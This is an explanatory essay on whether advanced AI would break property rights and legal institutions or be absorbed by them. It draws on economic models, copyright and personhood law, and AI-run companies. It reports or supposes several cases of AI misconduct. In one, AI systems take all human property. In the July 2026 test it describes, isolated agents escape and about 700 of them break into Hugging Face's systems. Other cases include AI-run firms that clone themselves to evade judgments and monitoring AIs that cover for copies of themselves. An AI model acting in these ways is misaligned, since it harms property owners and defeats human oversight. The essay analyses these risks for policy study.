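# Would Advanced AI Break Property Rights and Institutions, or Be Absorbed by Them?

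## What property rights are, and what breaking or absorbing them would mean

Most households of working age live mainly on wages. If artificial intelligence (AI) comes to do most of the work people are now paid for, those households will depend on what they own and what the law entitles them to receive. Economists, lawyers and AI researchers disagree about whether these claims would hold. Some expect absorption, in which legislatures, courts, companies and markets fit AI into existing law and change that law through legal procedures. Others expect rupture, in which authorities stop enforcing existing claims or someone overrides them without following any lawful procedure. The dispute covers houses, pensions and company shares, as well as AI systems and the computers that run them.

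### What makes a claim hold

A property right is a claim to use a thing, earn from it, exclude others from it and transfer it, which other people respect and a state enforces. Lawyers often call this a bundle of rights, because different people can hold different parts of it. A landlord who lets a flat keeps the rent and the right to sell, but gives up the use of the rooms until the lease ends. A shareholder can collect dividends and sell her shares, but she cannot take a computer from the company's offices. So a forecast that "property" will survive is too broad, because some of these rights could last while others disappear.

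Enforcement of property rights has several layers. A registry records who owns a house. If a stranger moves in, the owner sues, a judge checks the registry and orders the stranger out, and the police carry out the order. Few owners ever go through this. Strangers stay out from habit and because they expect the court and the police to side with the owner. Banks lend against houses on the same expectation.

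Writers on AI disagree about what sustains property rights. *On Owning Galaxies*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that property always rests on somebody's violence and power, and that titles are entries in government databases. Guive Assadi's *The case for AI property rights* stresses expectation, arguing that owners leave one another's property alone even where taking it would be easy, because each fears being next once expropriation (taking property without compensation) becomes normal. Both force and expectation matter, since no police force could guard every house if the population stopped believing in titles, and that belief would not last long if the police never came. A forecaster using the force account has to ask who will be strongest, while one using the expectation account has to ask who would still lose from a general breakdown.

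According to Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), the government enforces contracts and protects property within a country, but there is anarchy among states. A German pension fund with a stake in an American data centre therefore relies on American courts and whatever pressure Germany can apply.

Unclear ownership can also do damage before anyone takes anything. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026), a legal article on who should own AI systems that act on their own, says that when ownership is unclear, assets sit idle, nobody maintains them, fraud gets easier, and owners cannot borrow against what they have. Suppose two companies and a ministry all claim the same data centre. No bank will accept it as security, and none of the three will pay for new chips that another might end up with.

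### Capital, wages and Ricardo's machine

Labour is human work, and wages are the pay for it. Capital is everything productive except human labour, along with the financial claims on it. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a 2025 essay by the economist Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, gives the chair and scissors in a barber's shop as examples. The capital share is the part of national income that goes to owners of capital. In rich countries it has historically ranged from 20 to 40 per cent. Transfers are government payments that require no work or property in return, such as a state pension or a universal basic income. The law backs both transfers and land titles, but a recipient cannot sell a transfer, and the next legislature can shrink it.

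Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that does nearly all cognitive work at least as well as people. People use the term loosely, and some researchers already apply it to current models. Full automation matters more for wages. It means that machines can do all economically useful work, including manual work, at lower cost than people.

David Ricardo, one of the founders of economics, showed how workers can lose their living while every property right stays intact. His example is in "On Machinery", a chapter he added to the third edition of *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* in 1821. A capitalist has £20,000, of which £7,000 is in buildings and tools and £13,000 pays workers. They produce food and other necessaries worth £15,000 a year, which gives him a profit of £2,000. One year he sets half the men to building a machine. He ends that year with a machine worth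 £7,500 and necessaries worth £7,500, besides the original £7,000. After he takes his usual £2,000 profit out of the necessaries, his capital is still £20,000 and nobody has stolen anything, but only £5,500 is now available for wages, down from £13,000.

Ricardo did not conclude that governments should discourage machines. He thought that inventions arrive gradually, that cheaper goods would let capitalists save more and hire again, and that a country that refused machinery would drive its capital abroad. He argued that capital kept at home would always create some demand for labour because "machinery cannot be worked without the assistance of men", an assumption that fails under full automation.

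The chapter reversed Ricardo's earlier view, and the argument over it leads to the present debate about AI and property. In 1819 he had told the House of Commons that machinery did not lessen the demand for labour. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, think he probably changed his mind because of events, as power looms were spreading and the real wages of handloom weavers more than halved between 1806 and 1820. His follower J. R. McCulloch saw at once that the new doctrine could weaken the case for protecting property. If it were sound, he protested in a letter printed in *The Works and Correspondence of David Ricardo*, "the laws against the Luddites are a disgrace to the Statute book". Those laws protected owners from workers who broke their machines. Ricardo replied on 30 June 1821 that if machinery could do all the work that labour does, there would be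 no demand for labour. Acemoglu and Johnson applied the weavers' experience to AI. Trammell asked in his essay who would end up with the capital once machines could do all the work, *On Owning Galaxies* disputed the premise that anyone's property titles would survive that long, and by 2026 other writers were proposing that AI systems should own property themselves.

### Five outcomes

People who say that property will or will not survive AI may mean any of five outcomes. Consider a retired nurse who owns a flat and $200,000 in a fund that holds company shares.

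In the best case, existing property claims are still honored and more people come to hold them. Her fund pays more each year, and people who began with nothing gain stakes, perhaps because the state gives every citizen shares in a public fund.

Property claims can also be honored while wealth becomes more concentrated. Suppose an owner's fund doubles in value while total wealth grows tenfold. She can buy more than before, but her share of the total has fallen by four fifths. This is called dilution, where an owner keeps everything she had but most of the new wealth goes to others. Whether it hurts her depends on what she wants to buy. She will be able to afford cheap manufactured goods, but people with larger shares will outbid her for a house by the sea.

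Another possibility is that claims remain valid on paper but no longer give their owners control. The nurse's fund still votes at shareholders' meetings, but its votes no longer affect what the company does. *On Owning Galaxies* imagines a chief executive who has aligned a powerful AI to himself alone, and asks whether he would step down because the board had the legal right to remove him. Owners may also lose control without anyone seizing it, if managers hand one decision after another to AI systems because competitors who do so gain market share.

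A government may move the fund's shares in AI companies to a state account and pay nothing for them. Doing this by decree, against the constitution, would be rupture. But a legislature could also properly pass a statute that allows it, which would be absorption, because the law would have changed by its own procedure. The nurse would be just as poor either way, so a forecast of absorption does not by itself mean that an owner will keep anything.

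Finally, AI systems may override human claims. In this case, they run the registry, the payment system and the security forces, and they stop acting on the owner's title, leaving her no court to appeal to.

| Outcome | Is the law intact? | Who owns | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims hold and spread | Yes | Most people, directly or through funds | Owners and voters |
| Claims hold and concentrate | Yes | A few people own most; the rest keep a shrinking share | Large owners, and voters as far as they still have a say |
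| Claims hold on paper without control | In form only | The same people as before | Whoever runs the AI systems, or the systems themselves |
| A government takes the property | Broken, or rewritten by statute | The state, or people it favours | Officials |
| AI systems override human claims | No | In practice, no human | The AI systems |

The borders between these are not sharp. A tax of nearly 100 per cent on income from capital would leave legal ownership unchanged but send almost all of that income to the public. Owners would keep the right to exclude others and the right to sell, but lose the right to earn income from their capital, which is the main reason most investors own it.

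### What a forecast has to state

Two people can agree on all the economics and still predict different rows of that table because they assume different things about the AI. Five assumptions account for most of the disagreement.

How much property matters to people depends on how complete automation is. While some essential task still needs people, those who do it can command high wages, and property matters less to them. Once no such task remains, a person without capital or transfers has no income.

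Whether institutions can absorb advanced AI may depend on the speed of takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to far stronger AI. Institutions can be slow to adapt. Acemoglu and Johnson note that less than a tenth of British men could vote before 1832, by which time the weavers' wages had long since collapsed, and that wider prosperity came only after about 1850. A legislature that needs a decade to write a new tax can absorb a slow change, but it may act too late to shape a fast one.

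Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues what its makers or users intend, so its effect on property depends on whose intentions the AI follows. An AI loyal to one executive would help him take control from the shareholders. *On Owning Galaxies* points out that an AI devoted to humanity at large might see no reason to preserve whatever distribution of wealth existed when it arrived. A commenter on that post describes a more mundane and perhaps likelier kind, an AI that follows its company's written specification and obeys national law. Under that kind, money could keep its value simply because nobody had replaced it.

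Assadi's argument from mutual fear holds only if there are many owners of comparable strength. A single dominant AI that nobody can threaten has no reason to fear that its own property will be taken next. Even if there are many AIs, they might respect one another's property but not people's.

Companies have legal personhood, which means they can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued in their own name. *AI Rights for Human Safety* proposes giving AIs the same private-law rights. *Against Coercion* (2026) would have each AI own its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the computers it needs. Assadi defends letting AIs own property in *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), an AXRP podcast interview. If any such proposal became law, capital could pass from humans to AIs through ordinary sales and investments.

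### One model, two answers

A survey of tax and transfer policies shows how much hangs on these choices. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, build a single simple economy and run it through several futures. Physical capital, which includes computers and robots, does things in the world, but only under instructions. People and AI supply the instructions. If $H$ is human cognitive work and $AI$ is the work of AI systems, the total supply of instructions is

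$$S = \left(\beta H^{\omega} + (1-\beta)\,AI^{\omega}\right)^{1/\omega}$$

where $\beta$ is a weight between 0 and 1, and $\omega$ measures how easily AI can stand in for people. When $\omega$ is negative the two are gross complements, like left and right shoes, and a glut of one makes the other more valuable. When $\omega$ lies between 0 and 1 they are gross substitutes: more of one raises that one's share of income.

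People's share of the income that instructions earn depends heavily on $\omega$. Suppose $\beta$ is one half and AI supplies a hundred times as much cognitive work as people do. People then receive 99 per cent of that income if $\omega = -1$, but only about 9 per cent if $\omega = 0.5$.

Growiec and colleagues then describe five futures. In the first, AI stays a tool ($\omega$ below 0). Output rises, but human thought remains scarce, so AI's share of income eventually shrinks towards zero and inequality returns towards its earlier level after a temporary rise. Automating some essential tasks but not others eventually has the same result, but it takes longer, with more growth and possibly a longer period of high inequality. Transformative AI, which can do every economically valuable task better than people, instead makes human work dispensable. Computers and robots become the bottleneck, and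 the capital share rises towards 100 per cent. The income does not go to AI software either, because it can be copied onto any hardware that will run it and so stops being scarce.

In those three futures, people own the capital. The fourth is a dual human–AI economy, in which AI systems control and invest their own proceeds, whether managers granted them this authority or the systems seized it. Both sides accumulate computers and robots, but the AI side grows faster, so the human share of the economy shrinks. In the fifth, the two economies come into conflict over energy, land or minerals, and the AI systems disregard human property rights and take everything.

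In both the tool case and the dual economy, human titles are secure and inequality among people may rise and then fall back. Anyone who watched only the courts and the inequality statistics could mistake one for the other. But in the tool case people still earn most of the income from cognitive work, while in the dual economy most of the growth belongs to the AI economy. If the human economy starts at 100 and grows by 3 per cent a year, and the AI economy starts at 10 and grows by 30 per cent, they are equal after about ten years. After twenty, people produce 81 per cent more than at the start, but their share of the total has dropped from 91 per cent to just under 9, without any AI breaking a contract or taking a house.

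Property rights therefore survive in both futures, but people keep most of the income in only one. This difference comes from two of the five assumptions: how complete automation is and whether AIs may own things. Growiec and colleagues state that the dual economy lasts only as long as the AI systems respect human ownership of physical capital, but their equations do not explain why the systems would. A growing gap in strength between AIs and humans, together with competition for land and energy, gives some reason to doubt that they would.

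### Assuming what one set out to show

The most common error in this debate is to cite a sound economic argument as evidence for its own assumption. A writer assumes that shares, deeds and contracts stay in force, and works out that under full automation the owners of capital would receive nearly all income. A reader then cites the conclusion, that shareholders will own nearly everything, as a reason to think that shares will still be honored, which the writer had assumed from the start.

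The writers usually state the assumptions behind their results, but other people tend to leave them out when repeating those results. Trammell says the aim is to explore what follows if one accepts "Piketty's model", the French economist Thomas Piketty's account of how wealth concentrates when the rich save more and earn higher returns. Growiec and colleagues say their policy analysis assumes that humanity has avoided an AI takeover.

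Writing the forecast as a product of two probabilities keeps explicit the assumption that human claims will hold. Suppose a reader thinks it 60 per cent likely that they will, and an essay persuades her that extreme concentration is 90 per cent likely if they do. Her forecast that both will happen is 0.6 × 0.9, or 54 per cent. If she had started from 20 per cent, the same essay would have brought her to 18 per cent. The essay can change her estimate of how likely concentration is if claims hold, but her estimate of whether they will hold has to come from other evidence, about governments, AI systems and who controls the means of enforcement.

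A model that predicts extreme concentration of wealth under secure property rights also gives some reason to ask how long those rights would stay secure. If a handful of people stood to own almost everything, voters and officials would have a stronger motive to rewrite the rules, and Trammell notes that people regard inequality from inherited capital as less just than inequality from work. McCulloch had the same worry about the Luddites.

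Forecasts that AI will break property rights can also be circular. *On Owning Galaxies* argues that property rests on power, that AI will be far more powerful than people, and that human property titles will therefore fall. Its examples are the Spanish taking Aztec gold and the vulnerability of Venezuela's oil. But the power to take property does not imply a desire to take it. The police of any modern state could empty any citizen's house tomorrow, and mostly they do not. The post does supply a motive, which is that a superintelligent AI would rather keep the universe than hand it over to people. But an AI with that preference is one its makers failed to align, so the forecast is only as strong as the case for expecting that failure.

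## How existing law and institutions could absorb AI

People who think an AI company has wronged them already take it to court. In *Big AI to humanity*, Butterick (2026) counted 142 American lawsuits over the training of AI on copyrighted works; he represents the plaintiffs in eight of them. In one such case Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, agreed in 2025 to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book. Existing courts handle these cases, and absorption would mean that existing law and institutions keep working as AI takes over more of what people and firms do. How likely that is depends on which parts of the law already fit AI, and which fit only while people are closely enough involved to be held responsible.

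### AI as a company's property

In law, an AI system is a company's property. It has no rights or duties, so the company's leaders can make nearly every decision about it, as *AI Rights for Human Safety* points out. The company owns its chips as ordinary equipment, protects the model's weights as a trade secret, and sells customers a licence to use the system. If the company goes bankrupt, a trustee can sell all of these assets to pay its creditors.

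Ownership is less certain for the things an AI makes. In 2019 the computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied to register the copyright in a picture called "A Recent Entrance to Paradise", naming his program, the Creativity Machine, as the sole author and himself as the owner (Sterne Kessler, *Cert Denied, but One Thing Is Cert-ain*). The US Copyright Office refused because no human had made the picture. A federal appeals court agreed in 2025, holding that copyright does not cover works made entirely by an autonomous AI system (Knobbe Martens, *Thaler v. Perlmutter*). On 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined, without comment, to hear Thaler's appeal (Bomboy, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*, 2026). The Court could still take up human authorship in a later case, according to Morgan Lewis' *Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone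 Can Create Copyrighted Works* (2026).

Thaler had already lost on patents, where he named another of his systems, DABUS, as an inventor. In 2022 the federal appeals court that hears patent cases held that only a natural person can be an inventor. The US Supreme Court let that ruling stand in 2023, and the UK Supreme Court reached the same result later that year. In *The Final Word?*, Schneider (2026) wrote that the 2026 refusal ended Thaler's efforts, at least for now.

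The courts ruled that when a work has no human author, nobody owns a copyright in it, including the person who owns the machine. They did not set a general rule against AI owning things. A company whose AI designs a poster without human help therefore cannot use copyright to stop a rival from printing it. The company can keep a design secret, or have an employee do enough of the work to count as its author, but it may still own less of what it creates as it automates more of the work.

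### Contracts that no person reads

Machines have been making contracts for decades. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute that every American state except New York has adopted, allows two programs to form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. In ordinary agency law, an agent is a person who acts for someone else and can bind them to a deal. Software is not an agent in that sense, even if it is called one. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a 2006 summary of American law that judges often follow, treats a program as a tool of whoever uses it. The contract still binds the user, so the other party is in much the same position as if the program were an agent.

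Air Canada tried to avoid liability for its chatbot's mistake in 2024. The chatbot had wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip, and the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected the idea and ordered the airline to pay the customer about C$800.

Existing law fits AI less well when a case depends on what someone knew or meant. In 2017 a fault on the Singapore cryptocurrency exchange Quoine caused trades at about 250 times the market price, in favour of the trading firm B2C2. Quoine cancelled them, arguing that they were obvious mistakes. Since only programs had made the trades, Singapore's highest court asked in 2020 what B2C2's programmer had known and intended when he wrote the software. It found that he had not set out to exploit an error, and that Quoine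 had broken its contract. That approach works for a program that follows fixed rules, because a person chose them. It is much harder to apply to a system trained on data when its makers could not have predicted the offers it would make.

### Putting a price on harm

Tort law lets an injured person claim money from whoever wrongfully caused the injury, which gives companies a reason to be careful. A firm facing a 1 per cent chance of a $1 million claim should be willing to spend up to $10,000 to remove the risk. Insurance turns that risk into a yearly premium, and insurers can charge careful firms less.

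The victim usually has to prove negligence, meaning that the defendant took less care than a reasonable firm would have. This can be hard when nobody can explain why a model did what it did. Product liability avoids part of the problem because the victim only has to show that the product was defective. A revised EU directive counts software, including AI, as a product, and member states must apply it to products sold after 9 December 2026.

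Tort law also fails when the harm exceeds what the defendant can pay. Suppose a company worth $10 billion runs a one-in-a-thousand risk of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the company can lose only what it has, so its own expected loss is $10 million. Its financial incentive to prevent the harm is therefore a hundredth of what it should be. The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts award punitive damages in smaller accidents that could easily have been disasters, so that companies pay for the larger risk while they still can. Insurers have started to limit their exposure. From January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, offered wording that excludes harm from generative AI from ordinary business liability cover. If many insurers use it, a lot of AI risk will have no insurance premium attached.

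### One order for compressors

Suppose a cold-storage company, Northside, rents an AI agent from a developer to run its warehouse. In March the agent orders forty compressors for $400,000, with delivery by May, and pays a $100,000 deposit. No employee reads the order. The supplier misses the deadline and stops answering messages. To keep the food cold, the agent runs the old compressors past their rated load. One bursts, and the escaping ammonia injures a visiting lorry driver.

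The agent owns no property. The developer owns the model, which Northside has a licence to use, and the supplier still owns the compressors it never delivered.

The contract is between Northside and the supplier. Under American sales law, the supplier owes Northside its $100,000 deposit. If Northside has to pay another seller $460,000 for the same machines, the supplier also owes the extra $60,000, for a total of $160,000. The contract binds Northside equally, so if the supplier had delivered, Northside could not have refused to pay on the ground that only software had agreed to the deal.

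The driver sues Northside. Her lawyers argue that a careful warehouse operator would not have let software exceed a safety limit without alerting anyone. If she wins $900,000, Northside's insurer pays, unless the policy excludes AI. She can also sue the developer and argue that the agent was a defective product. Northside may want the developer to share the cost, but the software licence probably caps what the developer owes Northside, perhaps at a year's fees. The cap does not limit the driver's claim, because she never signed the licence.

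She probably has no claim against the supplier, even though its default started the trouble. In *H. R. Moch Co. v. Rensselaer Water Co.* (1928), a water company broke its contract with a city by letting hydrant pressure fall, and a warehouse burned down. New York's highest court held that the company owed the warehouse's owner nothing. Nobody sues the AI agent, because it has no money and cannot be a party to a case.

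Present law handles all of this without strain, but only because Northside is a real business with managers, assets and insurance.

### A company with nobody in it

A company is a legal person, so software that controls a company can use the company's rights without having any of its own. The law professor Shawn Bayern described in 2014 and 2015 how someone might arrange this under American law. A person forms a limited liability company (LLC) and becomes its only member (owner). She signs an operating agreement that requires the company to do whatever a program decides, puts money into the company, and resigns. The company still has its bank account and can make contracts, but no human owns or runs it. Under the model statute that many states follow, an LLC dissolves after ninety days without members. Bayern argued that the operating agreement could override this rule, or that two such companies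 could own each other.

Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, agreed in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) that this was possible and thought it dangerous, because criminals could use companies that no one can arrest. He doubted that states would close the gap, since they compete for registration fees. The lawyer Matthew Scherer replied that Bayern had misread the statutes and that courts would not accept a company with no members. They all argued from the wording of statutes, without a court ruling on such a company.

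Several American states have passed laws denying AI legal personhood. Idaho passed the first in 2022, after its sponsor warned colleagues about orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots, according to *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026). The law, reprinted in *Idaho Legislation*, does not change the status of existing kinds of companies. North Dakota followed in 2023. Since May 2024, Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) has barred government bodies in the state from recognising legal personhood in AI, plants, land or the weather. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) counted at least nine states with such laws or bills, including a bill that Oklahoma's House passed by 94 votes to 2, and criticised them as premature. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio?* counts twelve states and adds Tennessee to those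 that have enacted a law.

These statutes stop an AI from being a legal person, but the wording of Idaho's and Utah's does not stop it from running a company or other legal person. An official who registers Bayern's company recognises the company, not the software. A bill in Ohio would go further. BeInCrypto reports that it would bar AI from serving as an officer, director or manager and from holding property, and would make a human answer for any offence. The sponsor of Oklahoma's measure said that AI should have no more rights than a hammer, as SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* reported. The comparison describes present law well, but it assumes that a person is controlling the AI.

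Argentina's government wants to allow AI-run companies and still have a person to hold responsible. President Javier Milei sent the Senate a bill in May 2026 to create a legal category for these companies (PYMNTS, *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss*, 2026), and senators were studying it in June (iProfesional, *Habilitarían empresas manejadas por inteligencia artificial y sin empleados*, 2026). The bill requires a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability (Stanciuc, *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans*, 2026).

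Copying makes the problem worse. *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law* (Markovic, 2026) reports two researchers' warning that AI-run companies could hold corporate rights and escape accountability by cloning themselves. If Northside were such a company, its software could register a second company once the driver sued, move the money there and continue operating. She would then win a $900,000 judgment against a company with no money. Creditors can already ask a court to reverse such transfers, but she would first have to find the second company. Registering a company can take minutes and a lawsuit takes months at best, so by then the software might have moved the money to a third.

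### Tax and competition law

Companies pay tax on their profits whoever does the work, so tax law can absorb an AI-run business easily enough. But governments raise much of their money from taxes on wages. Suppose an American firm pays its staff $8 million a year and replaces them with AI that costs $3 million. The government loses about $1.2 million in payroll taxes, at 15.3 per cent. The firm's profit rises by about $5.6 million, including its own share of the payroll taxes it no longer pays, and the 21 per cent federal tax on that profit raises about $1.2 million. The extra corporate tax roughly offsets the lost payroll taxes, but not the income tax the workers paid. Profits are also easier to move abroad than wages.

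In simulations that the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues published in 2020, simple pricing programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating and without anyone telling them to. American competition law punishes firms that agree to fix prices, but it generally allows a firm to watch its rivals' prices and match them. It also allows a firm to become a monopoly by making a better product. An AI company that took over an industry by outcompeting everyone else might therefore not break competition law.

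### How the law absorbed the corporation

Legislatures and courts have already absorbed one kind of powerful non-human actor, the corporation. *AI Rights for Human Safety* describes corporations as intelligent, misaligned agents. Fitting them into English law took about three centuries.

At first the Crown granted each company its own charter, as it did for the East India Company in 1600. In 1720, during a speculative boom in shares, Parliament banned most companies without a charter, and the ban lasted until 1825. An 1844 act let people form a company by registering it. An 1855 act introduced limited liability, so shareholders could lose what they had invested but not their other property. In 1897 the House of Lords confirmed in *Salomon v. Salomon* that a company is a separate legal person from its owner, even if it has only one real owner. So even after Parliament decided to allow the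 modern form, it took about fifty years to settle.

Lawmakers adapted the law a good deal. They made the share a kind of property in its own right and required companies to register and publish information so that lenders could judge them.

Many people lost their property while the law was adapting. When the City of Glasgow Bank failed in 1878, its shareholders still had unlimited liability, and only 254 of 1,819 remained solvent. Property law was applied as written, and shareholders lost their houses. In the United States, Standard Oil formed its trust in 1882, but Congress did not pass the Sherman Act against monopolies until 1890, and the Supreme Court did not break up the company until 1911.

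The East India Company is a more worrying case. It took over the taxation of Bengal in 1765 and had an army of about 200,000 men by the early nineteenth century. In 1793 it rewrote land rights in Bengal, making the zamindars, who had collected the land tax, landowners at the expense of the peasants' customary claims. Parliament started to regulate the company in 1773, but the Crown did not take over its government of India until 1858. Many people in Bengal lost their property rights under the company, but its shareholders in London kept theirs and collected dividends until the state bought them out in 1874.

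The corporation is an encouraging but limited precedent. It was chosen with hindsight, because we know that the law eventually absorbed it. Also, while the law adapted, corporations could act only through people. Judges could fine or imprison directors, and a clerk could refuse an order or tell the newspapers. A company run entirely by AI would have no such people in it.

### Who sets the pace

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will take decades to transform the economy, which would give legislators more time to adapt than a five-year transformation would. They divide this process into four stages: inventing new AI methods, building products, deciding to adopt them, and diffusion. During diffusion, organisations change their structure and societies change their laws and norms to suit the technology (Second Thoughts, *Lab vs. Life*). Each stage has its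 own speed limit, so a breakthrough in the laboratory does not speed up everything that follows.

Electricity shows how slow the later stages can be. Electric motors supplied about 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and passed half only around 1919. Owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with one big motor, and much more from rebuilding the factory around many small motors.

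In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restate Kapoor and Narayanan's earlier view, with more weight on how much AI could change. They call advanced AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the chance that it will automate AI research. But they still expect human and organisational change to set the pace. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. They go on to ask how trials could be made faster. In their view, institutions are a source of stability but also need serious reform.

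If the argument is right, owners benefit, because whatever delays AI's effects also gives legislatures time to respond. The argument is strongest in fields such as medicine, where the law itself requires a slow step. It is less useful for a fast takeoff, which the 2025 essay rejects at the outset and therefore does not examine, so citing the essay as evidence against a fast takeoff would be circular.

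The argument also applies mainly to existing organisations. A new firm made up only of AI would not have to retrain staff or rearrange departments, as an old firm does. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, models what could happen if such AI firms became good at coordinating.

Their starting point is a question that the economist Ronald Coase asked in 1937: why doesn't one giant firm do everything? The usual answer is that coordination gets harder as a firm grows. Workers gain from dividing up the work, but they spend more time in meetings, lose information at each handover and start to pursue their own aims. In the paper's simplest example, output per worker in a firm of $m$ workers is

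$$\frac{F}{m} = L \, e^{\phi m/(1+m)} \, (1+m)^{c-1}$$

where $L$ is how skilled the workers are, $\phi$ is the gain from dividing up the work (set at 1.75), and $c$ is how well they coordinate. As long as $c$ is below 1, output per worker peaks at a best size of

$$m^* = \frac{\phi}{1-c} - 1$$

Skill does not appear in this second formula, so greater skill makes a firm more productive but not larger. Better coordination raises the best size, slowly at first and then very fast. The best size is 6 workers when $c$ is 0.75, 34 when it is 0.95 and 174 when it is 0.99. When $c$ is 1 or more, there is no best size, because a larger firm always produces more per worker. One giant AI firm then takes over production if the market is large enough, though small markets can still support human firms.

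People can lose their jobs in this model well before that point. In one run, Imas and colleagues hold the AI's skills fixed and let its coordination improve. All twelve human specialists keep their jobs until $c$ reaches about 0.85, when all-AI firms become cheaper than all-human firms and all twelve specialists lose their jobs. No human firm had to reorganise for this to happen, so the slowness of human organisations didn't delay it.

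Current AI systems are far from this. Toby Ord, a philosopher, estimated how the results of a group of AI agents grow with its size, and Imas and colleagues interpret his figures as a coordination score of between 0.48 and 0.68. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 475* that this means ten agents achieve only as much as one agent given three to five times the computing effort. With those scores, the formula above would give a best firm size of two to five agents. Imas and colleagues also cite tests in which groups of agents failed at 41 to 87 per cent of their tasks. They note that Ord's figures leave out speed, one real advantage of groups.

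The paper offers scenarios, not forecasts. It assumes that anyone can rent as many copies of the AI as they like at a fixed price, and it leaves out regulators. Imas and colleagues concede that regulation, competition between AI suppliers and limited computing power could all prevent a single giant firm, according to 凤凰网's *0裁员，专家工资先降30%！DeepMind联创推演AI第一刀* (2026), a Chinese news report on their work. So the model does not refute Kapoor and colleagues, but it does identify a measurable condition under which their argument would no longer hold. There might be little warning, however. Imas and colleagues point out that when an economy is close to the tipping point, an improvement in coordination too small to show up on any benchmark could reorganise it.

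### What absorption requires

The most obvious requirement is time. Thaler applied for his copyright in 2019, and it took until 2026 for the courts to settle whether a machine can be an author. In those seven years, an AI economy growing by 30 per cent a year, as in the earlier example of a dual economy, would reach more than six times its original size. Legislatures can move much faster when they agree. In 2008 Congress passed a $700 billion bank rescue less than three weeks after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed. But legislatures don't agree on most questions about AI, and laws passed quickly can be bad.

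Courts also need someone to hold responsible. Imas and colleagues describe a cybersecurity test in July 2026 in which about 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages. About 700 then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A victim of such a break-in could sue whoever ran the test. Criminal prosecution would be harder, because hacking laws generally require that a person meant to break in, and perhaps nobody did here.

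*AI Rights for Human Safety* argues that laws designed to hold humans accountable will fail once AIs operate without human oversight, and that an AI with nothing to lose has no reason to fear a penalty. It proposes letting AIs own property that a court could take away. Argentina's bill instead relies on a human guarantor, which is simpler. But few wealthy people would accept unlimited liability for a system they cannot supervise, so the role may go to people who also have nothing to lose. Compulsory insurance would help if insurers were willing to sell it.

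Even when it is clear who the defendant is, someone has to detect the offence. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev et al. (2025) expect AI agents to trade with one another at a scale and speed beyond direct human oversight. Suppose agents sign 10 million contracts a day, and a regulator has 500 inspectors who can each check 20 a day. The inspectors will see one contract in a thousand. If a company gains $1,000 by cheating on a contract, the fine has to exceed $1 million to make cheating unprofitable, and a shell company with $10,000 in the bank cannot pay that. The regulator could use AI to check every contract, but it would then depend on that AI to report any cheating it found, including cheating by other copies of the same model.

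## Estimating whether people without wages would be richer

Even if courts keep enforcing every deed and contract, most people of working age could still lose the income they live on. *Life after work* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) argues that most of them would still end up much richer. Wages might fall below subsistence, the least a person needs to stay alive, but people also receive dividends, rent and government transfers, and these could grow by more than wages shrink. All three writers work at Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all jobs, and their essay ends by inviting software engineers to join. Because they have a stake in the answer, their evidence and calculations should be checked.

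### Groups that have already stopped working

On traditional farms, children started helping at about age five. Then reapers, steel ploughs and combine harvesters raised how much food an hour of work could produce, and families stopped needing what their children earned. Governments set up mass schooling and outlawed child labour. Barnett and colleagues say politics played a part in this but wealth made it possible, and they expect adults to follow children out of work.

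This is good evidence that rich societies let people stop working, but weaker evidence about who supports them afterwards. Children who left the mills had parents who could earn more each decade and who fed them without being legally required to. An adult who loses her job to a machine has no one to support her in that way, unless a relative owns capital.

Public social spending is more relevant, since it involves strangers supporting strangers. It covers pensions, health care, disability and unemployment benefits, and help for families. Barnett and colleagues note that in developed countries it has risen from less than 10 per cent of GDP (the value of everything a country produces in a year) in the early twentieth century to between 15 and 35 per cent now. But it rose while most adults had jobs and paid tax on their wages. The average tax take in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries,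 reached a record 34.1 per cent of GDP in 2024, and OECD (2025) attributed the rise to taxes on labour. Full automation would remove most of the labour income that those taxes are levied on.

Their third example is Qatar, where migrants make up about 94 per cent of the workforce and only citizens qualify for most state benefits. Citizens can retire at 50, on a minimum pension of more than $5,700 a month. Barnett and colleagues suggest that after full automation, all of humanity could live like Qatari citizens, with thousands of robots per person doing the work that migrants do in Qatar.

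Qatar shows that a population can live well mainly on work done by others. However, its government gets much of its money from natural gas that the state already owns, so it can pay pensions without first taxing a private owner. The migrants who do much of this work also live in Qatar but get little of the wealth, because a person's share depends on citizenship. This matters if "most people" means most people in the world.

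### How far wages could fall

The case for a collapse in wages comes from Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI. It starts from a standard formula for a country's output:

$$Y = A\,L^{a}K^{b}W^{c}, \qquad a+b+c=1$$

Here $A$ is the level of technology, $L$ is labour, $K$ is capital such as factories and roads, and $W$ is land. In a competitive market, employers pay a worker roughly what one more worker would add to output:

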